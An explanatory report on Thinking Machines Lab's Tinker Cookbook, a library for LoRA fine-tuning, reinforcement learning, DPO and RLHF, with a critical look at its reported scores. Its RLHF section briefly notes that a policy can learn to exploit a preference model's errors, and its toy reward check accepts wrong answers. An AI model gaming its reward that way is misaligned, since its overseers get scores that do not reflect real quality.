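# The Tinker Cookbook: Thinking Machines Lab's open-source library for post-training language models

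## What the Tinker Cookbook is and how it works with Tinker

The Tinker Cookbook is an open-source Python library for adapting language models to new tasks. It contains complete, runnable training examples, called recipes, and the code they share. Its publisher, Thinking Machines Lab, is an artificial intelligence company that former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025. The company released the library on October 1, 2025, together with its first commercial product, Tinker, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Tinker is a hosted service that runs customers' Python training scripts by doing the heavy computation on the company's clusters. The Cookbook sends its training work to Tinker.

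In its launch announcement, Thinking Machines Lab described the intended users as "researchers and hackers" who want to control algorithms and data without running a cluster. The lab wrote that Tinker's basic operations can express most training methods, but that good results depend on getting many details right. It therefore added the Cookbook, which supplies implementations with those details filled in.

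### Post-training and LoRA

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is any training after that. It can include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Tinker's customers post-train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

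Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Tinker instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, a weight matrix *W* becomes *W′* = *W* + *BA*. If *W* is *n* × *n*, then *B* is *n* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, where the rank *r* is a small number, 32 by default. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at the default rank trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. Because the original weights never change, many customers can train on top of the same copy of a model, which lowers the price for each.

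Thinking Machines Lab reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, and in supervised training on small and medium datasets. It falls behind when a dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. As a very rough rule for supervised training, the lab recommends at least as many LoRA parameters as there are tokens in the answers the model is learning from. The lab sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in showing that LoRA works well, but it also reports weaknesses, including worse performance at large batch sizes that a higher rank doesn't fix.

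### Tinker's four calls

Four functions connect a customer's code to the lab's machines, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026):

- `sample` takes a prompt and returns tokens that the model generates. In reinforcement learning these are the answers the model will learn from. In supervised training they mostly serve to check progress.
- `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and a loss function, a formula for how far the model's predictions are from the target. It computes the loss and then the gradients, meaning how each trainable number should change to reduce that loss. The model itself stays as it was.
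- `optim_step` applies the gradients and so changes the model. The user sets the learning rate, which governs the size of the change.
- `save_state` stores the current weights under a name, as a checkpoint that a later run can pick up.

The Tinker SDK is the client package that sends these requests. Its reference page, Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, describes the Adam optimizer behind `optim_step` as identical to PyTorch's AdamW, except that weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) is off by default. Checkpoints last indefinitely unless the user sets an expiry of between one hour and ten years. Sampling goes through a separate client, which by default holds a fixed snapshot of the weights. A reinforcement learning script therefore has to publish new weights and fetch a new client during training, or it will keep sampling from an outdated model.

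The training calls immediately return a placeholder for a result that arrives later. Tinker executes requests in the order it receives them, so a script can queue the weight update before the gradient computation has returned its result. Waiting for each reply before sending the next request slows down every step, and is an easy mistake to make when writing a training loop for the first time.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's early documentation, the user controls training through a Python script that runs on an ordinary CPU. The user supplies the datasets, environments, loss functions, training loop and evaluations, while the lab runs the distributed training and handles hardware failures. Users can also write new loss functions, which by default run locally on the log probabilities that Tinker returns. Switching from a small model to a very large one requires changing a single string.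 The lab says the data stays under the customer's control, although the training tokens are sent to the lab's servers, and it promises never to train on them.

### What the Cookbook adds to the SDK

Written directly against the SDK, a small supervised run looks like this in outline:

```python
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", rank=32).result()

for step, batch in enumerate(my_batches):
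    gradients = trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    update = trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
    print(step, gradients.result(), update.result())
    if step % 20 == 0:
        trainer.save_state(f"step-{step}").result()
```

With the Cookbook, the user describes the run and hands it over:

```python
config = train.Config(
    model_name="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", lora_rank=32, learning_rate=1e-4,
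    dataset_builder=my_dataset, log_path="runs/first",
    eval_every=10, save_every=20)

asyncio.run(train.main(config))
```

The hand-written version is short because it leaves out evaluation, a lasting log, a way to resume after a crash, and the code that makes `my_batches`. `train.main` handles all of these, but the user still has to choose the data. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Supervised Learning*, it connects to Tinker, builds the dataset, and then calls `forward_backward` and `optim_step` for each batch, running evaluations and saving checkpoints at the intervals set in the configuration. It also overlaps the requests for speed, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Get Started*.

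The recipes write training metrics to one file and a record of every checkpoint to another, and can also send the metrics to Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking experiments. If a new run uses an existing log directory, the user can resume the old run or overwrite it. The default log directory is under `/tmp`, which many systems clear on restart, so it is safer to choose another directory for a long run.

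Reinforcement learning needs more parts, because the model has to generate answers and receive scores before any training step. The Cookbook splits this into an `Env`, which poses a task and returns a reward; an `EnvGroupBuilder`, which makes a group of environments whose rewards the training loop compares; and an `RLDataset`, which supplies the groups in batches. For plain questions and answers, the user only needs to write two short functions, one that returns the question and one that checks the answer. The Cookbook runs the training loop, but the user is responsible for making the check reliable. In the lab's toy example, the question is 2 + 3 and any response containing the character "5" gets full marks, so an answer of 15 would pass.

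Thinking Machines Lab recommends the SDK to people who want control over every call and the Cookbook to people who want a ready-made pipeline, and expects most users to need both. In practice, their uses overlap. The lab's beginner tutorial on a first supervised run with a LoRA training client imports Cookbook code to turn conversations into training data.

### The parts of the library

Tinker takes tokens, while people keep their data as chat messages, and each family of models uses its own arrangement of special tokens around every turn. A renderer converts messages to the right tokens and converts the model's output back to a message. Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.renderers.Renderer* requires each renderer to format a message, parse a response, and supply the stop sequences that mark where an answer ends. Some renderers do more, such as stripping a model's earlier reasoning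 out of the conversation history. This code is dull and easy to get slightly wrong, which is one of the better reasons to use the library.

Two functions help users choose LoRA settings. LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and the lab says that people who keep their old rate often wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly. The first function returns the factor by which to multiply the old rate, which is currently 10 for every model. The second counts the LoRA parameters for a given model and rank, which users need in order to apply the rule of thumb about dataset size.

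The README of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* lists 12 evaluation benchmarks whose scores the lab has checked against published results, including the mathematics tests GSM8K and AIME 2026 and the science test GPQA. The documentation's overview page advertises more than 20, but that count includes tests such as SWE-bench, which the README labels experimental, so 12 is the safer number. The lab warns that system prompts, length limits, temperature and timeouts can all change a score significantly, and says it documents its settings beside every score it reports.

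The Cookbook includes tools to download trained weights from Tinker, merge them into the original model or export them as a separate adapter, and publish the result on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

Four minimal scripts are the natural place to start reading. `sl_loop.py` and `rl_loop.py` implement a supervised loop and a reinforcement learning loop with direct calls to Tinker, while `sl_basic.py` and `rl_basic.py` do the same through the Cookbook's configuration objects. More than 20 interactive notebooks cover topics from a first call to custom environments and weight export. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorials* recommends running the notebooks against a recent copy of the repository, because the stable package can lag behind them.

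The lab also provides instructions for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. Its *Development tips* recommends pointing an agent at the top folder of the repository, where a file named `AGENTS.md` explains the code. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can install two sets of instructions, one for planning and running experiments and one for diagnosing slow runs, hangs and renderer errors.

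The full recipes make up the rest. As of November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Cookbook Recipes* listed 16 kinds:

| Type | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers | Chat fine-tuning on conversation datasets such as Tulu 3; image classification |
| Reinforcement learning on scored tasks | Mathematics; competitive programming; question answering with a retrieval tool; forecasting real events; command-line tasks in the Harbor format; environments from Prime Intellect's public hub |
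| Learning from judgements | Preference learning; grading by a language model against a rubric |
| Distillation | Learning from a teacher model; absorbing a long prompt; self-distillation (SDFT) |
| Multi-agent training | Play against another model or against itself |
| Other | True Thinking Score; decision model |

Distillation here means training a model to imitate the answers of a better-informed one, which may be a stronger model or the same model given a long set of instructions. The True Thinking Score measures how much a model's written reasoning affects its final answer, and doesn't train the model. The decision model returns a probability for each of several choices. Each recipe comes with launch commands and the expected performance. The programming and retrieval recipes replicate two earlier published projects, DeepCoder and Search-R1, so readers can compare their results with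 the published ones.

### Release history

Tinker opened on October 1, 2025 as a private beta with a waitlist, and was free at first. Groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley had already used it, and so had Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that trained a Qwen model on AI control tasks. According to SiliconANGLE, the Cookbook then covered a little over half a dozen workflows.

Thinking Machines Lab ended Tinker's waitlist on December 12, 2025. *Tinker*, the lab's post on general availability, also announced the service's first models that accept images and the image classification recipe to go with them. By May 2026, version 0.4.0 of the *Tinker Cookbook*, the latest release found for this report, was available on the public Python package index. The lab also offers nightly builds.

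Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*, published on July 15, 2026, introduced the first open-weights model the lab had trained from scratch. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and it takes audio as well as text and images. The Cookbook gained audio recipes for it, which the lab documents in *Audio* rather than in the main recipe index. They cover speech transcription and the classification of speaking style, with workflows for supervised learning, reinforcement learning and evaluation. According to the lab's *Using Inkling*, users can switch an existing Cookbook script to Inkling by installing one optional package and changing the model name.

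In its anniversary post of October 15, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab said it had added more than 20 models to the original 14, with sizes from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. The lab wrote that its first customers were researchers, and that demand from large companies had since shifted its attention toward speed, security and serving finished models. It presented the Cookbook as a joint project with its users, and credited research grantees and early customers with inspiring the forecasting and self-distillation recipes. The README's 2026 text still defers outside code contributions until "after our private beta is over", though the beta had ended many months earlier.

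## Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The Cookbook has two basic training loops, one for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT dataset starts out as a list of conversations. The user can put them in a JSONL file, with one conversation per line, or wrap an existing dataset from Hugging Face. The renderer gives every token in a conversation a weight *w*: 1 if the model should learn to produce it, 0 if it only serves as context. The loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens that count:

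loss = −Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) / Σ *w*ₜ

By default, training uses only the last assistant message. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 201*, a short conversation about naked mole rats has 100 tokens, of which 32 have weight 1. Training on every assistant message raises that to 47. Users can also include tool calls, train on every token, or select individual messages. The default is sensible unless the earlier replies are good, in which case it discards useful training data.

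A falling training loss is weak evidence by itself that fine-tuning has worked. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 102* trains Qwen3.5-4B for 15 steps on the same eight conversations about Tinker, and the loss drops from 2.43 to 0.0009. The model then reproduces the trained answers almost word for word. But when it is asked how to save a checkpoint, which the training data didn't cover, its answer includes functions that don't exist. A held-out test set helps catch this, and the Cookbook's dataset builders can return one alongside the training data.

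**Learning rate and rank.** Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 09* recommends a small sweep, such as three learning rates by two LoRA ranks, and gives reference results on the Tulu 3 chat dataset. For Nemotron Nano 30B at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, raising the rank from 4 to 64 cut the test loss from 0.5482 to 0.5449. Halving the learning rate at rank 64 raised the loss to 0.5501, which is worse than rank 4 at the original rate. The lab concludes that the learning rate matters more than rank and that rank 32 is enough for most tasks. These results are consistent with that conclusion, although all the differences are small.

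The `get_lr` function suggests a starting point for the learning rate. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *SL hyperparams*, it takes a base rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, multiplies it by 10 for LoRA, and adjusts for the width of the model. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives 4.91 × 10⁻⁴. In Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the function supports only Llama and Qwen models and raises an error for any others, so people training DeepSeek, Kimi or Nemotron models need to use the sweep instead.

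Rank 32 gives a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 66 million trainable parameters, which should be enough for up to about 66 million answer tokens under the lab's rule of thumb from the previous section.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Chat SFT* documents two runs that turn Qwen3-8B-Base into a chat model, both at rank 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The expected test loss is 1.788 after 140 steps on the NoRobots dataset and 0.50 after 1,740 steps on Tulu 3. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 17% and 61%, respectively, on (geometric) average. Because the two test sets contain different text, comparing the losses mostly doesn't show which model is better, but the figures are useful for checking that a new installation works.

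Using the wrong renderer, such as one that formats Qwen data with the special tokens of the Kimi models, doesn't crash training. Tinker receives a valid list of tokens, computes a loss and updates the model, and the loss falls as the model adapts to the wrong format. The problem appears later, when an application prompts the model in the proper format and gets worse answers, or answers that don't stop.

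The choice of renderer matters even within a model family. Qwen3.5 has two renderers. One ends the prompt with an open reasoning marker, so that the model reasons before it answers, while the other inserts an empty, closed reasoning block so that it answers directly. If training uses one and deployment uses the other, the deployed model gets prompts that end differently from those it was fine-tuned on.

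*Verification & correctness*, part of the documentation for a separate chat-formatting library called Chat Bricks, describes the same failure, in which the model quietly gets worse and the user blames the data. It recommends comparing the formatted text byte for byte with the output of the model's official template, then comparing the token numbers. Cookbook users can run the same check, since the default renderers are supposed to match Hugging Face's templates exactly.

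### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Ordinary SFT often makes a model worse at things outside the new dataset. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is meant to prevent this by having the model learn from its own answers. The model acts as both a teacher, which receives the question and an expert's answer, and a student, which receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. A chart in Thinking Machines Lab's anniversary post shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tool-use accuracy rising from 42.9% to 63.2% with SFT and to 70.6% with SDFT. These results come from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, the Improbable AI Lab and ETH Zurich. Its experiments used Hugging Face's TRL library and full fine-tuning on a single GPU, not Tinker or LoRA. SDFT used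 about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long, but the model's average on six unrelated benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 65.4%, compared with 56.0% after SFT.

The Cookbook's results on tool use are less favorable to SDFT. Thinking Machines Lab's *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports a rerun of the researchers' code on the same model, in which SFT scored 65.98% and four SDFT variants scored from 67.01% to 69.07%. These scores are consistent with a test of 97 questions, on which SDFT's lead would be one to three questions. The lab then ran its own version on Tinker with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This version compares only the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position and never updates the teacher. With this version, the best SFT run scored 69.07% on tool use and the best SDFT run scored 67.01%.

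SDFT did preserve other skills better. After training on tool use, the SFT models lost 9 to 17 points on science questions, while the SDFT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. But when the lab then trained on science at the highest of three learning rates, the SDFT model kept only 52% of its tool-use score, so the lab is too generous in calling SDFT's retention robust across learning rates. The lab also warns that the recipe will probably work poorly with Qwen's newer long-reasoning models unless users regenerate the example answers. The 7.4-point gain in the chart comes from one good academic experiment, and I would not expect Tinker customers to see the same gain.

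### One step of reinforcement learning

The Cookbook's RLVR recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04* writes out in full. One step goes like this:

1. The script samples a group of answers to the same problem from the current model, and keeps the probability the model gave each token.
2. A program scores every answer. For grade-school math, it extracts the number the model put in a box and compares it with the reference: 1 for a match, 0 otherwise.
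3. The script subtracts the group's mean score from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Tinker computes gradients weighted by the advantages, and updates the model.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any clumsy steps in a correct answer. The prompt's tokens have an advantage of zero.

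The loss multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. This corrects for any difference between the weights that generated the answer and the weights Tinker is updating.

If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The gradient is then zero and the model can't learn from the group, so the tutorial's script skips it.

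This is a serious problem when the model is weak. If it solves a problem 7% of the time, the chance that eight answers are all wrong is 0.93⁸, or 56%. The tutorial's printed run, which uses the Llama-3.1-8B base model and groups of eight, starts at 7.0% correct with 56% of groups skipped. Over ten steps, the skipped share ranges from 50% to 75%. The final accuracy is 7.8%, so the run doesn't show the improvement promised in the tutorial. Larger groups help because, at the same 7% success rate, the chance that 64 answers are all wrong is only about 1%.

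Thinking Machines Lab's *Your First RL Run*, an older page, describes a longer script that should bring the same base model to about 63% after 15 iterations, at about a minute each. It uses this reward:

reward = 1[correct] + 0.1 × (1[formatted] − 1)

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Formatted as requested | Not formatted as requested |
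|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Wrong** | 0 | −0.1 |

The small format penalty lets the model learn even from a group with no correct answers. If two of four wrong answers have the right format, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and the advantages are ±0.05.

The checker reads the answer from the box, but the format check also requires the model to end its turn properly, so a correct answer can still fail the format check. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 05*, a model answers "What is 15 * 23?" four times and hits the 512-token limit every time, so it fails the format check each time. The three correct answers each receive a reward of 0.9, and the wrong one receives −0.1. The advantages are 0.25 for each correct answer and −0.75 for the wrong one.

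### The environment classes

The `Env`, `EnvGroupBuilder` and `RLDataset` classes let users change the task without rewriting this loop.

The training loop uses each `Env` for a single attempt and then discards it. An `Env` returns the reward, a flag for whether the attempt is over and, in a task with several steps, the next prompt. For single questions, the library has a ready-made version called `ProblemEnv`, in which the user fills in the question, the answer check, the format check and the reference answer.

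An `EnvGroupBuilder` makes the group by creating several fresh copies of the same problem. It can also add a reward that depends on the group as a whole, and it cleans up afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 304* stresses in a code comment that the copies must all be of the same problem. If a group mixed easy and hard sums, the answers to the easy ones would get positive advantages just for being easy.

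An `RLDataset` returns one group builder per problem, so a batch of 64 groups with 16 answers each holds 64 problems and 1,024 answers.

### The documented math and programming runs

Thinking Machines Lab's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Solve Math Problems* gives commands and scores for MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The lab's *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* does the same for competitive programming, with scores on problems from February to May 2025 in LiveCodeBench v6.

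| Task | Model | Answers per group | Groups per batch | Learning rate | Token limit | Steps | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 | 180 | 0.838 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-9B | 64 | 32 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 | 220 | 0.9621 |
| GSM8K, smaller groups | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 64 | Not restated | Not restated | Not stated | 0.9447 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning on | 8 | 128 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 24,576 | 190 | 52.4% pass@1, 76.0% pass@8 |

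The GSM8K runs differ in both group size and number of groups. The run with groups of 64 generated 2,048 answers per step from 32 problems, while the run with groups of 8 generated 512 answers from 64 problems. The first run's higher score could come from its larger groups or just from generating four times as many answers per step.

The programming recipe is the only one of the three with scores from before training: 23.6% pass@1 and 34.3% pass@8. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator samples *n* answers, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes

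pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Pass@8 more than doubled, and after training the model did better with one attempt than it had with eight before. If training had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, pass@1 would have risen a lot but pass@8 very little.

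The recipe has to run a program to score it, and code from a half-trained model may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files. The recipe therefore runs each program in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the machine. The default sandbox is Sandbox Fusion, which runs locally in Docker. Users without Docker can rent sandboxes from the cloud company Modal.

The recipe uses DeepCoder's dataset and general approach, but DeepCoder trained a 14-billion-parameter model. A good score for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shows that the approach also works on a smaller model, but it doesn't confirm DeepCoder's result.

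### How far to trust the scores

All of these math and programming figures are the lab's own. The exact commands are a strength because anyone with a Tinker account can run them, but the lab reports few other details.

The biggest gap is that the math page gives no MATH or GSM8K score for Qwen3.5-9B before training. A recent 9-billion-parameter model may already do very well on grade-school problems, so a score of 0.9621 after training could reflect a large improvement or a small one. Neither page reports how much results vary between random seeds, and the log path for the MATH run names only seed 0.

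Some of the page is also out of date. The sample GSM8K answer appears under a command for Qwen but contains the special tokens that Llama models use to mark turns. In an older copy of Thinking Machines Lab's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Solve Math Problems*, found in a fork of the repository, the same answer appears under a command for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores of 0.9090 and 0.8824. The lab evidently updated the model and the scores but not the sample. Both versions also give the same expected rise in reward, from 0.66 to 1, for a warm-up arithmetic exercise, even though the model changed from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen. The new scores may still be correct, but the lab may not have rechecked every expected result when it changed models.

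The Cookbook's benchmark framework counts an answer that runs out of tokens as wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *Benchmarks Guide* gives the example of a model that scored 81.7% on all GSM8K questions and 95.6% on the ones it finished. For reasoning models, the lab recommends using the score on finished questions when comparing with published results. That score can overstate a model's ability, because the questions it excludes are probably harder than average.

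The same effect could inflate the gains from training. The MATH run allows only 512 tokens per answer, which is very little for a model that tends to reason at length, so part of what it learns may be to keep its answers short. The programming run has a far higher limit, but the lab doesn't say how many answers hit it before and after training. Some of the rise from 23.6% to 52.4% could come from more answers finishing within the limit.

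The lab's general warning that scores shift with prompts, token limits and temperature therefore applies to its own recipes. Similarly, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* notes that pass@1 depends on the number of samples and the sampling settings as well as on the model. The programming page doesn't give the temperature or the number of samples behind its scores. Thinking Machines Lab also labels the LiveCodeBench benchmark experimental.

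The framework makes it fairly easy to fill these gaps. It saves every answer, lets users list only the wrong ones, and can run the same tests on the base model and each checkpoint. Anyone who plans to rely on a recipe should make this comparison first, with identical settings and preferably several seeds.

Nobody outside the lab seems to have published a rerun of the Cookbook's math or programming recipes, though a small one would be easy to miss. The *TRL documentation* shows how to reproduce the lab's LoRA experiments with Hugging Face's training library, which helps show whether LoRA works but doesn't test the recipes.

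## Learning from preferences and training with other players

A program can check a sum, but it can't reliably tell which of two explanations is clearer or kinder. To train for qualities like these, developers ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The Cookbook has two main ways to learn from these comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a preference model to predict people's choices, then rewards the main model for answers that the preference model rates highly.

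### Choosing between DPO and RLHF

Thinking Machines Lab's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* points out that DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it needs no preference model. It also avoids the slow work of generating answers during training. DPO still takes more compute than SFT on the same text because it isn't one of Tinker's built-in loss functions. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, a custom loss requires an additional forward pass (one more run of the text through the model).

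DPO's weakness is that it only uses answers someone has already collected. In RLHF, the model writes new answers at every step, so training can correct its current mistakes. But the user has to get three training stages right, and the main model can learn to exploit the preference model's errors.

DPO is the sensible first choice for someone with a fixed set of comparisons. RLHF makes more sense for people with the resources to generate many answers and a way to check the results without the preference model.

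### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn as much reward as possible without drifting too far from a reference model. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the ideal model for this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as β log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO then assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The prompt term cancels out of the difference, so nobody has to know the reward itself. The loss for one pair is

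loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*))])

where π is the model in training, *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the rejected one. Training minimizes the average over all pairs.

Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −1, the preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

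With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.201, so training would do little to push the model further from the reference. This is why a higher β makes training more conservative. Users also can't compare losses across values of β. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 403*, the same probabilities produce losses of 0.662, 0.633 and 0.431 at β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

The lab recommends starting with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ or lower. It suggests one to three passes through the data, because DPO tends to overfit. The Cookbook includes loaders for Anthropic's HHH ("helpful, harmless, honest") comparison dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback.

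The DPO guides don't report a final result. An older copy of Thinking Machines Lab's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* prints a sample log from step 50, about 8% of the way through a run, alongside a command that trains Llama-3.2-1B on HHH. The loss is 0.684, and the model favors the preferred answer in 56.9% of pairs (145 of 255), only slightly better than guessing. The log also gives the wrong margin, 0.002 instead of the 0.021 difference between the two average rewards, apparently because the code applied β twice. The margins in the newer tutorial are correct.

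### Why the starting model matters for DPO

The lab advises that the starting model should already write answers like those in the preference data. This matters because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss, 0.554, as +2 and −1. But with −1 and −4, both answers have become less likely, including the preferred one, and the probability they lost has gone to other answers that may not be in the dataset.

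What the model learns from the comparisons is likely to carry over to its own answers if it already writes answers like those in the dataset. If the dataset's answers are very different, the model can reduce the loss by changing the probabilities of text it would almost never write, with unpredictable effects on the text it does write. The lab warns of "strange model behaviors" when the mismatch is large.

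It suggests two remedies. The first is to start with a light round of SFT, which moves the model toward the style of the data. The second is to sample pairs of answers from the model itself and have people compare them. This is better suited to fixing the model's own faults, but new human judgements are expensive.

### The three-stage RLHF pipeline

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 407* runs all three stages of RLHF on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model with no chat training. Each stage uses LoRA at rank 64 and a batch size of 256.

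| Stage | Data | Learning rate | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No Robots, a set of human-written answers to instructions | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Test loss falls from about 1.99 to 1.92 in 20 steps |
| Preference model | HHH comparisons | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Test loss falls from about 7 to 0.7 in 40 steps, and to about 0.55 by step 600 |
| Reinforcement learning | HHH prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Win rate rises from about 45% to 70% in 40 steps |

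The first two stages together take about 20 minutes, and 40 steps of the third take about an hour. A full pass through the HHH prompts would take about 630 steps and 15 hours.

The SFT stage produces the policy, the model that reinforcement learning later improves. The preference model starts from the same base model as the SFT stage. Given a prompt followed by two answers labeled A and B, it learns to predict the letter of the answer a person chose.

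The preference model's loss falls from 7 to 0.7 in the first 40 steps almost entirely because the model learns to reply with a letter. A loss of 7 means that the untrained model gives the correct letter a probability of about 0.1%. Always giving A and B equal chances would produce a loss of 0.693, so after 40 steps the model is still at the level of a coin flip. It learns about human preferences only during the later, much smaller drop to 0.55.

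### How the tournament assigns rewards

In the third stage, the policy generates four answers to each prompt, and the preference model compares every pair. The preference model's output, defined in `tinker_cookbook.preference.PreferenceModel`, ranges from −1 if answer A is strongly better to +1 if answer B is strongly better, with 0 for a tie.

In the tutorial, the four answers to each prompt form six pairs, and the preference model judges each pair in both orders. That makes 12 judgements per prompt and 3,072 per training step. Judging both orders protects against a model that favors whichever answer comes first. If the model always chose the first answer, every answer would win three of its six judgements and none would gain an advantage.

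Thinking Machines Lab's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward as based on each answer's "win fraction". Suppose the preference model ranks the four answers consistently, so that they win 6, 4, 2 and 0 of their six judgements:

| Answer | Wins | Win fraction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Second | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Third | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
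| Worst | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The documentation describes this rule only in words, and the code might instead average the signed scores from −1 to +1. This would make little difference, because an average signed score is twice the win fraction minus one, so the ranking would stay the same and the advantages would double.

With checkable rewards, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. The tournament avoids this problem because the policy can learn from any group in which the preference model rates some answers above others. But the rewards are relative, so the best of four terrible answers gets the same +0.50 as the best of four excellent ones.

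For the same reason, the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. One answer's win is another's loss, so the average win fraction in every group is 0.5. Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.rl.EnvGroupBuilder* calls this a zero-sum game between agents. Measuring progress in the tutorial requires a separate test on held-out HHH comparisons, presumably against the dataset's own answers, since a policy playing itself would stay at 50%.

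Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning from Preferences* also lists a simpler recipe, Shorter, that uses the same pairwise setup to train a model to write shorter answers. It is a good recipe to run first because anyone can check whether training worked by counting words.

### What a 98% win rate means

The lab expects the win rate in the tutorial to reach about 70% after 40 steps, with individual runs ranging from 65% to 80%. It expects 93% by step 60 and a plateau around 98% after about 200 steps.

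These figures are much weaker evidence than they look because the same preference model supplies the reward and judges the test. Testing on held-out prompts shows that the policy's gains carry over to new questions, but it can't show that people would prefer the answers.

The preference model isn't especially accurate, either. If its confidence is well calibrated, a loss of 0.55 means that it matches the human label on between 60% and 76% of pairs. The figure is 76% if the model is equally confident about every pair, and 60% if it is certain about some and gives even odds on the rest. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree about which answer is better, but a model this unreliable still gives a policy many chances to win without improving.

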